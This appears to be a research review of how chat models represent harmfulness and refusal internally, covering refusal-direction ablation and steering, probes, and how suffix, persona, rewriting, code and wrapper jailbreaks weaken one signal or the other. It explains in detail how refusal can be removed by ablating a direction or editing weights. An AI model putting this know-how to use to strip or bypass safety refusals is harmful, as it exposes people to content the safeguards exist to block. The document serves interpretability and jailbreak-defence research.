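# Harmfulness and Refusal Signals Inside Language Models After a Jailbreak, Turn by Turn

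## Reading harmfulness and refusal from a model's activations

A chat model is a language model trained to follow instructions and to decline requests that could lead to harm. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Most studies of jailbreaks report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a judge, usually another model, marks as answered. This rate doesn't show whether the model failed to detect that a request was harmful or detected the harm and answered anyway.

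Anyone with a model's weights can inspect every number the model computes while producing a reply. Researchers have used those numbers to estimate how strongly a model represents a request as harmful and, separately, how close it is to refusing. Most of this work concerns single requests. Conversations raise the further question of whether a model that has complied with a harmful request in one turn (one user message and the model's reply) will refuse the next as firmly as it would have at the start.

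### Tokens, layers and the two reading positions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Small chat models have around twenty layers and large ones eighty or more. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so that every token has a running total that later layers read and add to. This running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is the activation that the experiments measure. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the token at position $i$ passes through layer $l$ in two steps:

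$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention step collects information from the tokens up to and including position $i$. The MLP step, a small network inside the layer, processes token $i$ alone. Token $i$ therefore receives information from earlier tokens only through attention, and never receives any from later tokens.

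Before a conversation reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed marker tokens that show where each message begins and ends. A few of these tokens always come between the user's last word and the first word of the reply, which gives researchers two natural places to read activations. The request-end position is the last token of the user's message. The activation there can reflect the whole request but not the template tokens that follow. The reply-start position covers the template tokens between the message and the reply. An ordinary chat model produces the first word of its answer directly after these tokens, so whatever makes it more likely to begin with an apology or with "Sure" must already be present there.

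Researchers usually look for harmfulness at the user's last token and for refusal at the template token just before the reply. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, for instance, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) took their main readings at the template token, which they treat as the model's decision state, and cautioned that signals driven by the input may appear earlier, at the user's last token.

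### Difference in means, projection and ablation

The basic tool is a subtraction of averages. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and position each time, and take the difference between the two means:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

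Dividing $r$ by its own length gives the unit vector $\hat r$, which keeps the direction and drops the size. The projection of a new activation $x$ is the number $\hat r^\top x$, which measures how far $x$ lies along that direction, and it serves as the strength of the signal. Two interventions use the same vector. Activation addition puts $r$ into the stream, $x' = x + r$. Directional ablation takes out whatever part of $x$ lies along the direction:

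$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top x)$$

Suppose a toy model has only two activation values per token. Two harmful requests give the activations $(4,5)$ and $(2,5)$, and two harmless ones give $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The means are $(3,5)$ and $(0,1)$, so $r = (3,4)$. Its length is 5, so the unit vector is $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The projection onto $\hat r$ is 5.8 for the harmful mean and 0.8 for the harmless mean. A new harmful request at $(4,3)$ has a projection of $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 3 = 4.8$, close to that of the harmful mean. Ablation subtracts $4.8 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ and leaves $(1.12, -0.84)$, whose projection is zero. Adding $r$ to the harmless request at $(1,1)$ moves it to $(4,5)$, the activation of one of the harmful requests.

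Suppose someone wraps the request at $(4,3)$ in a jailbreak and its activation moves to $(4,-2)$. The projection drops to 0.8, the average for harmless requests, but the first coordinate stays at 4. That coordinate averages 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, so we would still classify the request as harmful if we measured along it. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so there are many more ways for one signal to fall while another stays high.

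The size of a projection depends on the model, layer and position, so knowing that the refusal signal fell by half means little without harmful and harmless reference levels from the same model, layer and position. Some papers instead report cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the length of the activation. For the request at $(4,3)$, it is $4.8/5 = 0.96$.

The meaning of a direction depends on the requests used to compute the two averages. If the model refused every harmful request in the set and answered every harmless one, the difference between the means reflects both harmfulness and refusal, and no calculation can separate them. Researchers need harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses, and with these they have found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. By convention, the harmfulness direction is the difference in activations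 between harmful and harmless requests, whether or not the model refuses them, and the refusal direction is the difference in activations between a model about to refuse and one about to comply.

### The refusal direction

The refusal direction in its current form goes back to Arditi and colleagues, who studied thirteen open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which gave a candidate vector for each layer and each template token after the instruction. They chose the candidate whose ablation most reduced refusals on a small validation set, provided that adding it caused refusals and ablating it barely changed the output on harmless requests. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only represent the first word of an apology. In nine of the thirteen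 models, the chosen vector came from the last template token, and in the two Llama 3 models it came from the marker that closes the user's message.

The main test used 100 harmful requests. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction at every layer and token lowered refusal rates, and the models produced content that a separate safety classifier marked as unsafe. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Ablation hardly changed general ability. Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% of a set of school mathematics problems with the direction ablated and 91.2% with it intact. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 2.3 points in the same model.

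Together, these two interventions make the claim causal. Removing the direction shows that the model needs it to refuse, and adding it shows that it is enough to produce a refusal. Arditi and colleagues were more careful about what the direction means, writing that "refusal direction" describes a function and that the vector might equally represent "harm" or "danger".

Their own results also limit the necessity claim. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B answered 79.9% of a standard set of harmful requests when the conversation had no system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of the context), but only 22.6% with the default one. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen 7B showed no such gap. So at least in the Llama 2 family, text placed well before the request could preserve most refusals after the direction was removed. The researchers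 could not explain the difference between families by the wording of the prompts alone.

### One direction or several

Later work has disputed the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They adjusted a vector until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, with a penalty for side effects. They found cones of such directions, in which any mixture of a few basis vectors with non-negative weights also controlled refusal. The cones had up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew.

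Two orthogonal directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one, the other grew weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. They therefore applied a stricter test, in which ablating one direction must leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer, and still found several directions that passed. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, ablating four or more of these together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that one dominant direction governs refusal in Llama 3 8B, while smaller directions represent features such as hypothetical narrative and role-play and strengthen or weaken the dominant one.

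Joad and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of eleven categories, from hate speech to incomplete requests. The directions were distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of them nevertheless had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, though the choice of direction changed how the model refused. Ablation showed clearer differences between the directions. Ablating a vector from one category usually removed only a minority of refusals on a common test pool, while ablating a vector averaged over all eleven removed 87% in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. They interpret the results as a shared core with specialised additions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports results that fit this interpretation. Adding a direction from refusals for lack of knowledge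 pushed the model towards explanations about what it did not know, and adding one from safety refusals pushed it towards explanations about harm.

The most recent paper, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), narrows the dispute considerably. It tests how many directions are needed to switch a behaviour on and off reliably, and counts a behaviour as one-dimensional when a second direction adds almost nothing. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, refusal that comes from safety training was one-dimensional by this test, though several different vectors controlled it about equally well. Refusal in general contexts, such as when a model is instructed to decline every request, was not one-dimensional, and even five directions failed to control it. The study covers only two small models, but its result makes both camps partly right, since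 one vector can be enough to control safety refusals without being the only one that does.

A projection onto a single safety-derived direction is therefore a reasonable but incomplete measure of safety refusal when measuring jailbreaks. A low projection shows that this component has weakened, but the model may still refuse because of another component, as the Llama 2 figures suggested.

### Refusal in the written reasoning

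Reasoning models are a further complication because they write a chain of thought before the reply, and the outcome can still change while they write. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, sampling five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. Answers that shared a chain agreed with one another much more than answers that shared only the prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost completely determined the outcome. In one distilled model (a small model trained on a larger one's output), one opening sentence could lead to consistent compliance and another with nearly the same meaning to consistent refusal. Ablating a refusal direction raised harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models, and it typically lowered their performance on harmless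 reasoning tests by 5 to 30%.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) separated the roles of activations and the chain of thought in refusal. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 100 harmful requests that it normally refused every time, steered its activations away from refusal, and varied how they treated the chain of thought.

| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
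|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| On | Original, held fixed | 39–43% |
| On | Removed | 70% |
| On | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | The one written under steering | 48% |

The original reasoning text counteracted the steering, which is why removing it helped. The last row is more relevant to conversations because the model ran without steering and had only the reasoning text from an earlier, steered run. That text alone turned about half the refusals into answers. Yang and colleagues tested only one model and did not establish which parts of the reasoning caused the effect. Despite these limits, the experiment is direct evidence that text can preserve an intervention's effect after the intervention ends.

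### Probes, and the difference between reading and using

Difference in means is one way of finding a direction. The other common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, here harmfulness, from activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the linear form as

$$\hat y = g(W h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are weights learned from labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. Averaging takes whatever separates the two group means, while training a probe looks for whatever separates the groups best.

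Probe papers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. In the toy example, the harmful requests project to 6.4 and 5.2 and the harmless ones to 1.4 and 0.2, so all four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 1.0. If a jailbreak lowers the 5.2 to 0.8, one of the four pairs is out of order and the AUROC falls to 0.75. If it instead lowers both harmful scores to 1.5, the AUROC stays at 1.0 although most of the signal has gone, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the projections. Two papers that seem to disagree about whether a signal survives may therefore have reported different measures, one the AUROC and the other the projections.

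Neither number shows that the model uses the signal. As the same survey points out, an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this gap using a probe that predicts truth and falsehood in Gemma-2-9B. They broke the activations down into a large dictionary of simpler features and ranked the features in two ways, by how much the probe relies on them and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing the shared features flipped 13 to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The study tested one probe in one model, and the probe predicted truth rather than harm.

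A model can also use information that a probe can barely extract, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found for object counts in the middle layers of image models. Counts in the final layers were easy to extract but did not influence the model's answer. A linear probe may also fail because the information is in a form it cannot pick up, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes in general terms, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

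If a probe still detects harmfulness in a request that a jailbroken model is answering, the model's activations still carry that information. This does not show that the information reaches the layers that produce refusals. Testing that requires an intervention, such as strengthening the signal and checking whether the refusal returns. The probe may also have learned only the vocabulary of harmful requests, in which case it will keep firing as long as those words are present.

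### What can persist between turns

At each turn, a standard chat model processes the whole conversation so far as one sequence of tokens, including the template markers. It has nowhere to keep an altered condition between turns, although people speak of a jailbreak persisting as if it did. To save time, the software normally caches the attention inputs already computed for the old tokens, but apart from rounding, these are the same values the model would compute again from the same text. By the two-step equation, only the weights, the token itself, and the earlier tokens, through attention, can affect how the model processes a new token.

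If a harmful request in the fifth turn produces a weaker refusal signal at the reply-start position than the same request does in a fresh conversation, and the weights are the same, the earlier text must have lowered the signal. Carry-over here means a lower refusal signal or more compliance on a new request because of earlier turns, and a reset means the signal returns to its strength in a fresh conversation. Since the earlier turns act only as text, an experimenter can delete them, shorten them or replace a compliant reply with a refusal, and see which change restores the signal.

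Arditi and colleagues showed one way that added text can weaken the refusal signal within a single request. They took one adversarial suffix, a machine-generated string that makes a model comply when it follows a harmful instruction, and attached it to 128 such instructions for Qwen 1.8B. The refusal signal at the last token fell to about the level of harmless requests. A random string of the same length left it high, so extra text alone does not explain the drop. The eight attention heads (the separate units inside the attention step) that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. The experiment tested only one suffix in one small model, and the suffix came after the harmful text in the same message. An earlier turn comes before the new request, often at some distance, so the heads may not shift their attention to it in the same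 way.

The argument doesn't cover two situations. The first is a change to the weights. Arditi and colleagues showed that editing a model's weight matrices so that they never write along the refusal direction is mathematically equivalent to ablating that direction at every step. The edited model has the same deficit in every turn and every new conversation, so a fresh conversation with it is no longer a baseline. The second occurs when a researcher steers activations during one turn and keeps the cache for the next. Later tokens can then attend to the altered cache entries until the cache is recomputed from the text.

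Otherwise, a reset doesn't require anything inside the model to recover. The model computes activations for the new request's tokens from scratch, and the refusal signal will return to full strength if attention at the reply-start position is mostly on those tokens rather than the older ones.

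## Single requests in which harm is registered and refusal fails

A jailbreak can succeed within a single request by disguising the harm, or by weakening the refusal while leaving the harm detectable. A monitor that detects harmfulness from the model's activations would catch only the second kind of attack.

### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the start of the reply

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) first gave three chat models the same plain harmful instructions with and without the template tokens that normally follow the user's message. Without those tokens, refusals fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models may not form their refusal signal until they process the template tokens, which is probably too strong, since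 most refusals survived in every model. A message without its closing tokens is also an unfamiliar input for a chat model, which could weaken refusal by itself. Still, the result gave them a reason to read the model's internal state separately at the end of the user's message and at the end of the template tokens.

For each layer and position they computed two average activations, one over harmful requests that the model refused and one over harmless requests that it answered. They then scored any other activation $h$ by which average it resembled more:

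$$s^l(h) = \cos\big(h,\ \mu^l_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h,\ \mu^l_{\text{answered harmless}}\big)$$

A positive score means the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. The informative cases are the mismatched ones, which were not used to compute the averages. These were harmful requests that the model answered without any jailbreak and harmless requests that it refused, mostly because they contain alarming words. For instance, Llama 3 declined to explain how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy.

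At the request-end position, the harmful requests that the model answered scored on average as harmful, and the harmless ones that it refused scored as harmless. At the reply-start position the pattern reversed, with each group's score matching whether the model had answered or refused. This held in all three models, though in Llama 2 the reversal appeared only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, from just before the end of the request to the last template token. Both groups scored according to harm in every model only at the request-end position.

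The harmless group also provides evidence that the score responds to more than the vocabulary of harmful requests. If it had picked up only the vocabulary, it would have rated questions like the one about strangling options as harmful, but on average it did not.

Each request has one harmfulness score, read at the end of the request, and one refusal score, read at the start of the reply, both averaged over all layers. In Llama 2, the two scores rose and fell together on requests that the model handled correctly. Harmless requests that it refused had low harmfulness scores, and many of the harmful requests that it answered still had positive ones. The dividing line at zero is a convention, and Zhao and colleagues note that the true boundary may lie elsewhere, since the groups probably overlap.

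### Steering, and a question with the answers reversed

To test whether the models use this information, Zhao and colleagues computed a direction for each signal. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the request-end position. The refusal direction is the difference between the mean activations for refused and answered requests at the reply-start position. They then added each direction to the activations of harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made the model refuse up to 94% of these requests, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse up to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the harmfulness signal contributes to refusal but is sometimes not enough to cause it.

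The harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, the activations of refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of answered requests −0.14. Changing either signal still led to refusals, so a refusal alone doesn't show which one the researchers had changed.

The reply inversion task separates them. After each request, the researchers appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. A judgement that a request is harmful now calls for a compliant-sounding word, and a judgement that it is harmless calls for a refusing one. If a direction carries the judgement of harm, adding it to a harmless request should turn "No" into "Certainly". If it carries only the tendency to refuse, "No"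 should stay. This is what they found in Qwen2:

| Request | Steering | Answer without steering | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | No | Moves to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | No | Mostly stays at "No" |
| Harmless | Away from refusal | No | Tends to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | Certainly | Moves to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Certainly | Stays at "Certainly" |

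The oddest result is in the third row, where steering away from refusal made the model answer that harmless requests could cause harm. This makes more sense as a tendency to use agreeable words than as a judgement about the requests. The refusal direction seems to act on how the reply begins, whatever the question. Results were consistent on Llama 3 and with other wordings of the question, although the researchers had to adapt the wording to each model because small models sometimes answered the original request instead of the question.

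An appendix to the paper describes a weakness in the comparison. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the appended question, where a judgement about the request ought to form. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every input token, including the template. The two interventions therefore differ in place as well as direction. This doesn't overturn the result, because if the refusal direction carried a judgement of harm, adding it to the request's own tokens should have changed the answer. But the experiment is better evidence that the harmfulness direction influences judgements of harm than it is of how the two directions compare.

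A single harmfulness direction does not fit every category of harm equally well. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, while its refusal direction had 0.89. Joad and colleagues found much lower similarities between refusal directions, but their eleven categories included reasons for refusing that are unrelated to harm. Zhao and colleagues also steered Qwen2 against each category's harmfulness direction to make it judge hateful and violent requests harmless. The matching direction worked on 100% of the requests, the one for political campaigning on 32%, and the average of all the categories' directions on 52%. So a jailbroken request can have a low reading on a general harmfulness direction because the direction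 fits its subject badly, even if the jailbreak did nothing to hide the harm.

### How often harmfulness survived in Zhao's jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues used these scores to examine three kinds of attack: machine-generated suffixes, persuasive rewrites of the request, and prepared wrapper texts that contain the request unchanged. Suffixes and wrappers generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewrites sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero too.

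"Some cases" is vague, but the paper contains a better count. The researchers built a detector that labels a request harmful whenever its harmfulness score is positive, and ran it on prompts that had successfully jailbroken each model. Its accuracy is therefore the share of successful jailbreaks in which the request still registered as harmful:

| Model | Suffix | Persuasive rewrite | Wrapper text |
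|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Suffixes almost never removed the harmfulness reading. Persuasion removed it in a quarter of cases in Qwen2 and in well over half in Llama 2. Wrapper texts left it in place in both Llama models but removed it in nearly half the cases in Qwen2, so the effect of an attack type also depends on the model.

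The Llama 2 figures are somewhat suspect. On a separate collection of real user messages, the Llama 2 detector correctly labeled only 35.3% of the safe ones as safe. A detector that labels most messages harmful will also label most jailbreaks harmful. The Llama 3 and Qwen2 detectors correctly labeled more than 80% of the safe messages, but only about a third of the unsafe ones. The jailbreak tests lack a control with harmless requests in the same wrappers, which would show whether the score responds to the request or to the wrapper.

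Low readings can also mislead. On a third dataset, the Qwen2 detector recognised only 21.5% of harmful sexual content. After the researchers added about 50 examples of it to the harmful average, the detector recognised 94.1%. The model had already been separating this content from harmless text, but the original average had not covered it. The same gap may explain why some of the persuasive rewrites in the table scored as harmless, although no one has tested this.

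### Persona, rewriting and code

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about a training method, measured both signals under three other attacks, chiefly in Llama 3.1 8B. It took the harmfulness direction from the request-end position and the refusal direction from the reply-start position, using the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for both. This is a weaker way of separating the signals than Zhao's, because a model refuses nearly all such harmful prompts, so only the position distinguishes the two directions.

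They also extended the measurement from the prompt to the reply. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: ordinary answers to harmless requests, refusals, and harmful answers obtained by ablating the refusal direction. The reply-side harmfulness direction is the mean for harmful answers minus the mean for ordinary ones, and the reply-side refusal direction is the mean for refusals minus the mean for harmful answers.

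The three attacks were DAN, a persona framing; PAIR, an automated method in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request; and CodeAttack, which turns the request into a programming task. The table shows the pattern at layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B for prompts that succeeded, with plain requests for comparison. Chua and colleagues report these projections in plots, so the entries are qualitative.

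| Prompt | Harmfulness at the end of the request | Refusal at the start of the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Persona (DAN) | High | Lowered | High |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | Negative | High | High |
| Code (CodeAttack) | Near the harmless level | Near the harmless level | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |

The persona attack, which combines several components that other researchers have tested separately, is the clearest case in which harm is registered but refusal is lost. The rewriting attack has the opposite effect, and the code attack leaves almost no trace of harm before the reply begins. Once the model is writing its answer, the readings for the persona and rewriting attacks are as high as those for plain harmful requests, while those for the code attack recover only partly. Chua and colleagues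 argue that the refusal signal returns too late, because the prompt has already committed the model to answering.

Two entries are hard to reconcile with the earlier evidence on refusal. In the rewriting attack, the refusal signal is high at the start of the reply, but the model complies. Perhaps this component of refusal was present and something else outweighed it. The refusal reading may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because layer 27 of 32 lies in the last fifth of the network, where a direction might represent only the first word of an apology. Chua and colleagues show that the harmfulness patterns extend over many layers. The harmfulness reading is positive from layer 12 to layer 28 under the persona attack. Under the rewriting attack it is negative in almost every layer, most strongly in the first few and the last few. The strong effect in the first layers suggests that the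 wording of the rewrite explains part of the negative reading, since the model has done little processing by then. Chua and colleagues attribute the negative reading to rewrites that resemble educational or safety-minded questions.

The high refusal reading during harmful answers is also puzzling. The reply-side refusal direction is defined as refusals minus harmful answers, so a harmful answer should score low on it. The high scores may arise because each attack's replies were projected at the token where the signal peaked, which favours high values. In the layer-by-layer profile, the code attack's refusal reading during the reply is negative in Llama's late layers, although the single-layer plot shows a moderate reading. The harmfulness signal plausibly returns during the reply, but whether the refusal signal also returns depends heavily on how it is measured.

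The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were less clear. The code attack again looked harmless before the reply, but the persona and rewriting attacks had moderate to high readings on both signals, so neither clearly removed just one. The persona attack was closer to plain harmful requests. The paper is also inconsistent about the rewriting attack in this model, since its layer-by-layer analysis describes the harmfulness reading as negative. The two reply-side directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27 in Qwen, compared with 0.27 in Llama, so the return of both signals in Qwen is nearly a single finding.

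Part of the general structure also appears in three more model families, Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Their harmfulness and refusal directions separate within the reply, and each resembles its counterpart from before the reply. How well the two directions separate before the reply varies between models. Chua and colleagues did not project the attacks onto these directions in the three families, so the table applies only to Llama and, loosely, Qwen.

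### Tying the two signals together

If a jailbroken model still registers harm, it should be possible to make that signal cause a refusal. The training method in the HARC paper attempts this. For harmful prompts, it penalises the model whenever either signal falls below a margin $m$:

$$L_h = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities of the activations with the two directions, and $m$ is 0.5. A matching term pushes both signals down on harmless prompts, and similar terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply. The rest of the training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its usual behaviour on harmless ones.

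After training, the persona and rewriting prompts moved into the region of plain harmful requests on both axes, while the code attack stayed with the harmless ones. Chua and colleagues explain that the penalty can only strengthen a signal that is already somewhat present in the activations. Attack success, measured as a judge's average score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, also fell more for the rewriting attack than for the code attack. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.47 to 0.06 for the rewriting attack and from 0.35 to 0.29 for the code attack. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it fell from 0.75 to 0.14 and from 0.42 to 0.34, respectively.

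This looks like causal evidence that the surviving harmfulness signal is usable, but a result from simpler training weakens the argument. Training Llama to write refusals, with no penalty on either direction, cut the rewriting attack's success rate to 0.05, though it raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 0.11 to 0.24. The full method lowered that refusal rate to 0.04. Tying the signals together appears to make refusals more accurate, but rewriting attacks succeed less often even without it.

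The code attack is the more informative case because simple refusal training made it worse in Llama, at 0.46. Applying the penalty only before the reply gave 0.27 and applying it only during the reply gave 0.22, which fits the finding that harm in code attacks appears mainly once the model is writing. In Qwen the order was reversed, with 0.27 before the reply and 0.33 during it. These are single training runs on 100 prompts per attack, so differences of this size may not be reliable.

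### The evidence that jailbreaks lower harmfulness

A broader study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), points the other way. It tested 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful prompts in seven chat models. Four were easy to jailbreak (two versions of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B), and three were Llama models that resisted most attacks. Earlier work had reported that Vicuna still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones under two kinds of jailbreak, and Ball and colleagues wanted to know whether that held more widely.

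To build their harmfulness direction, they had a chatbot rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one that kept the opening, the main verbs and most of the other words, so the difference in means could not come from vocabulary and sentence structure alone. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation at the end of each prompt, with and without the jailbreak. In Vicuna 13B, every jailbreak type they plotted lowered the similarity on average. The reduction was large in most of the easily jailbroken models and much smaller in MPT 7B, and they report similar patterns in the others.

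These are average reductions for each type of jailbreak, not the share of prompts in which the signal disappeared, so they can't be compared directly with Zhao's percentages. The study does show that a reduction is common and that its size is a poor guide to whether a jailbreak succeeds. Of the two types that lowered the harmfulness signal most, one embedded the question among unrelated writing tasks. The other asked for the answer as part of a set of poems and prose pieces, and it succeeded only about a third of the time in Vicuna 13B and Qwen. A villainous persona succeeded 96% of the time in Qwen with a comparatively small reduction.

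They then computed a jailbreak vector for each jailbreak type by subtracting the average activation for plain requests from the average for the same requests with the jailbreak. Subtracting one type's vector while the model processed a different type of jailbreak usually restored the refusal. To find out how much of this effect came from the vectors' harmfulness component, they removed that component from each vector and repeated the test. The table gives the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked.

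| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness component removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

Most of the vector's effect depended on the harmfulness component in Vicuna and Llama 2, but hardly any of it did in MPT. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central mechanism in almost all the models but not the only one. Results varied widely between jailbreak types, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points in the middle column for every model except MPT, and the Llama 2 test used only 37 prompts.

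It is unclear whether the direction found by Ball and colleagues measures harmfulness or refusal. They say they read it at the last token of the instruction. An earlier version of their paper, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024), examined only Vicuna 13B, and in its worked example the end of the instruction includes the marker that introduces the assistant's reply. Zhao and colleagues list the paper among those that took readings at this reply-start position, and argue that a jailbroken request may resemble a harmless one there simply because the model is about to answer both.

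Other details of the study also suggest that Ball and colleagues' direction contains a good deal of refusal. They validated it by adding it to harmless questions and obtaining refusals, but Zhao's harmfulness and refusal directions both pass that test, so it doesn't distinguish the two. In the 2024 version, similarity to the direction was high at the start of an ordinary refusal and declined as the refusal went on. With a jailbreak that asks for a conventional reply and then an unrestricted one, the similarity rose during the opening refusal and fell when the harmful answer began. A signal of harmful content should do the reverse, as Chua and colleagues' reply-side harmfulness reading does.

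The drop in the harmfulness signal probably doesn't reflect only a drop in refusal. In the 2026 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues computed a second harmfulness direction from the average of all tokens in the instruction, which reduces the weight of the final markers. The jailbreaks still lowered this signal, though by less in every model except MPT. The clearest support for their finding comes from the other two studies, which measured harmfulness at the end of the request and still found it suppressed by many persuasive rewrites and by the code attack.

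The 2024 version also reported exceptions to its general finding. Two jailbreaks, one asking for the answer as structured data and the other as an encyclopedia article, often left the harmfulness reading high while the model complied. They succeeded in 26% and 67% of attempts, respectively. Two others that garble the spelling gave negative readings and succeeded in fewer than 20% of attempts, perhaps because Vicuna often couldn't parse the text and so neither registered harm nor gave a useful answer.

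### Sorting attacks by the signal they lower

These measurements let us sort attacks by which signal they lower before the reply begins. Suffixes lower the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. Zhao's harmfulness reading survived in at least 91% of successful suffix attacks, and the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied reduced the refusal signal to the level of harmless requests. Persona prompts and wrapper texts belong in the same group for the Llama models, but this is less certain for Qwen, where nearly half of Zhao's wrappers also removed the harmfulness reading. Vicuna's fixed-format jailbreaks may belong here too, but the measurement behind them mixes the two signals.

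Persuasion and automated rewriting lower the harmfulness signal, but unevenly. Between 42% and 75% of Zhao's persuasive rewrites still registered as harmful, depending on the model, while Chua's rewriting attack gave negative harmfulness readings on average in Llama. Code attacks lower both the harmfulness and refusal signals. Rewrites and code puzzles probably have this effect because they change the request itself, so the model may have little to recognise until it starts writing the answer. A suffix or a persona adds text around a harmful request that remains legible.

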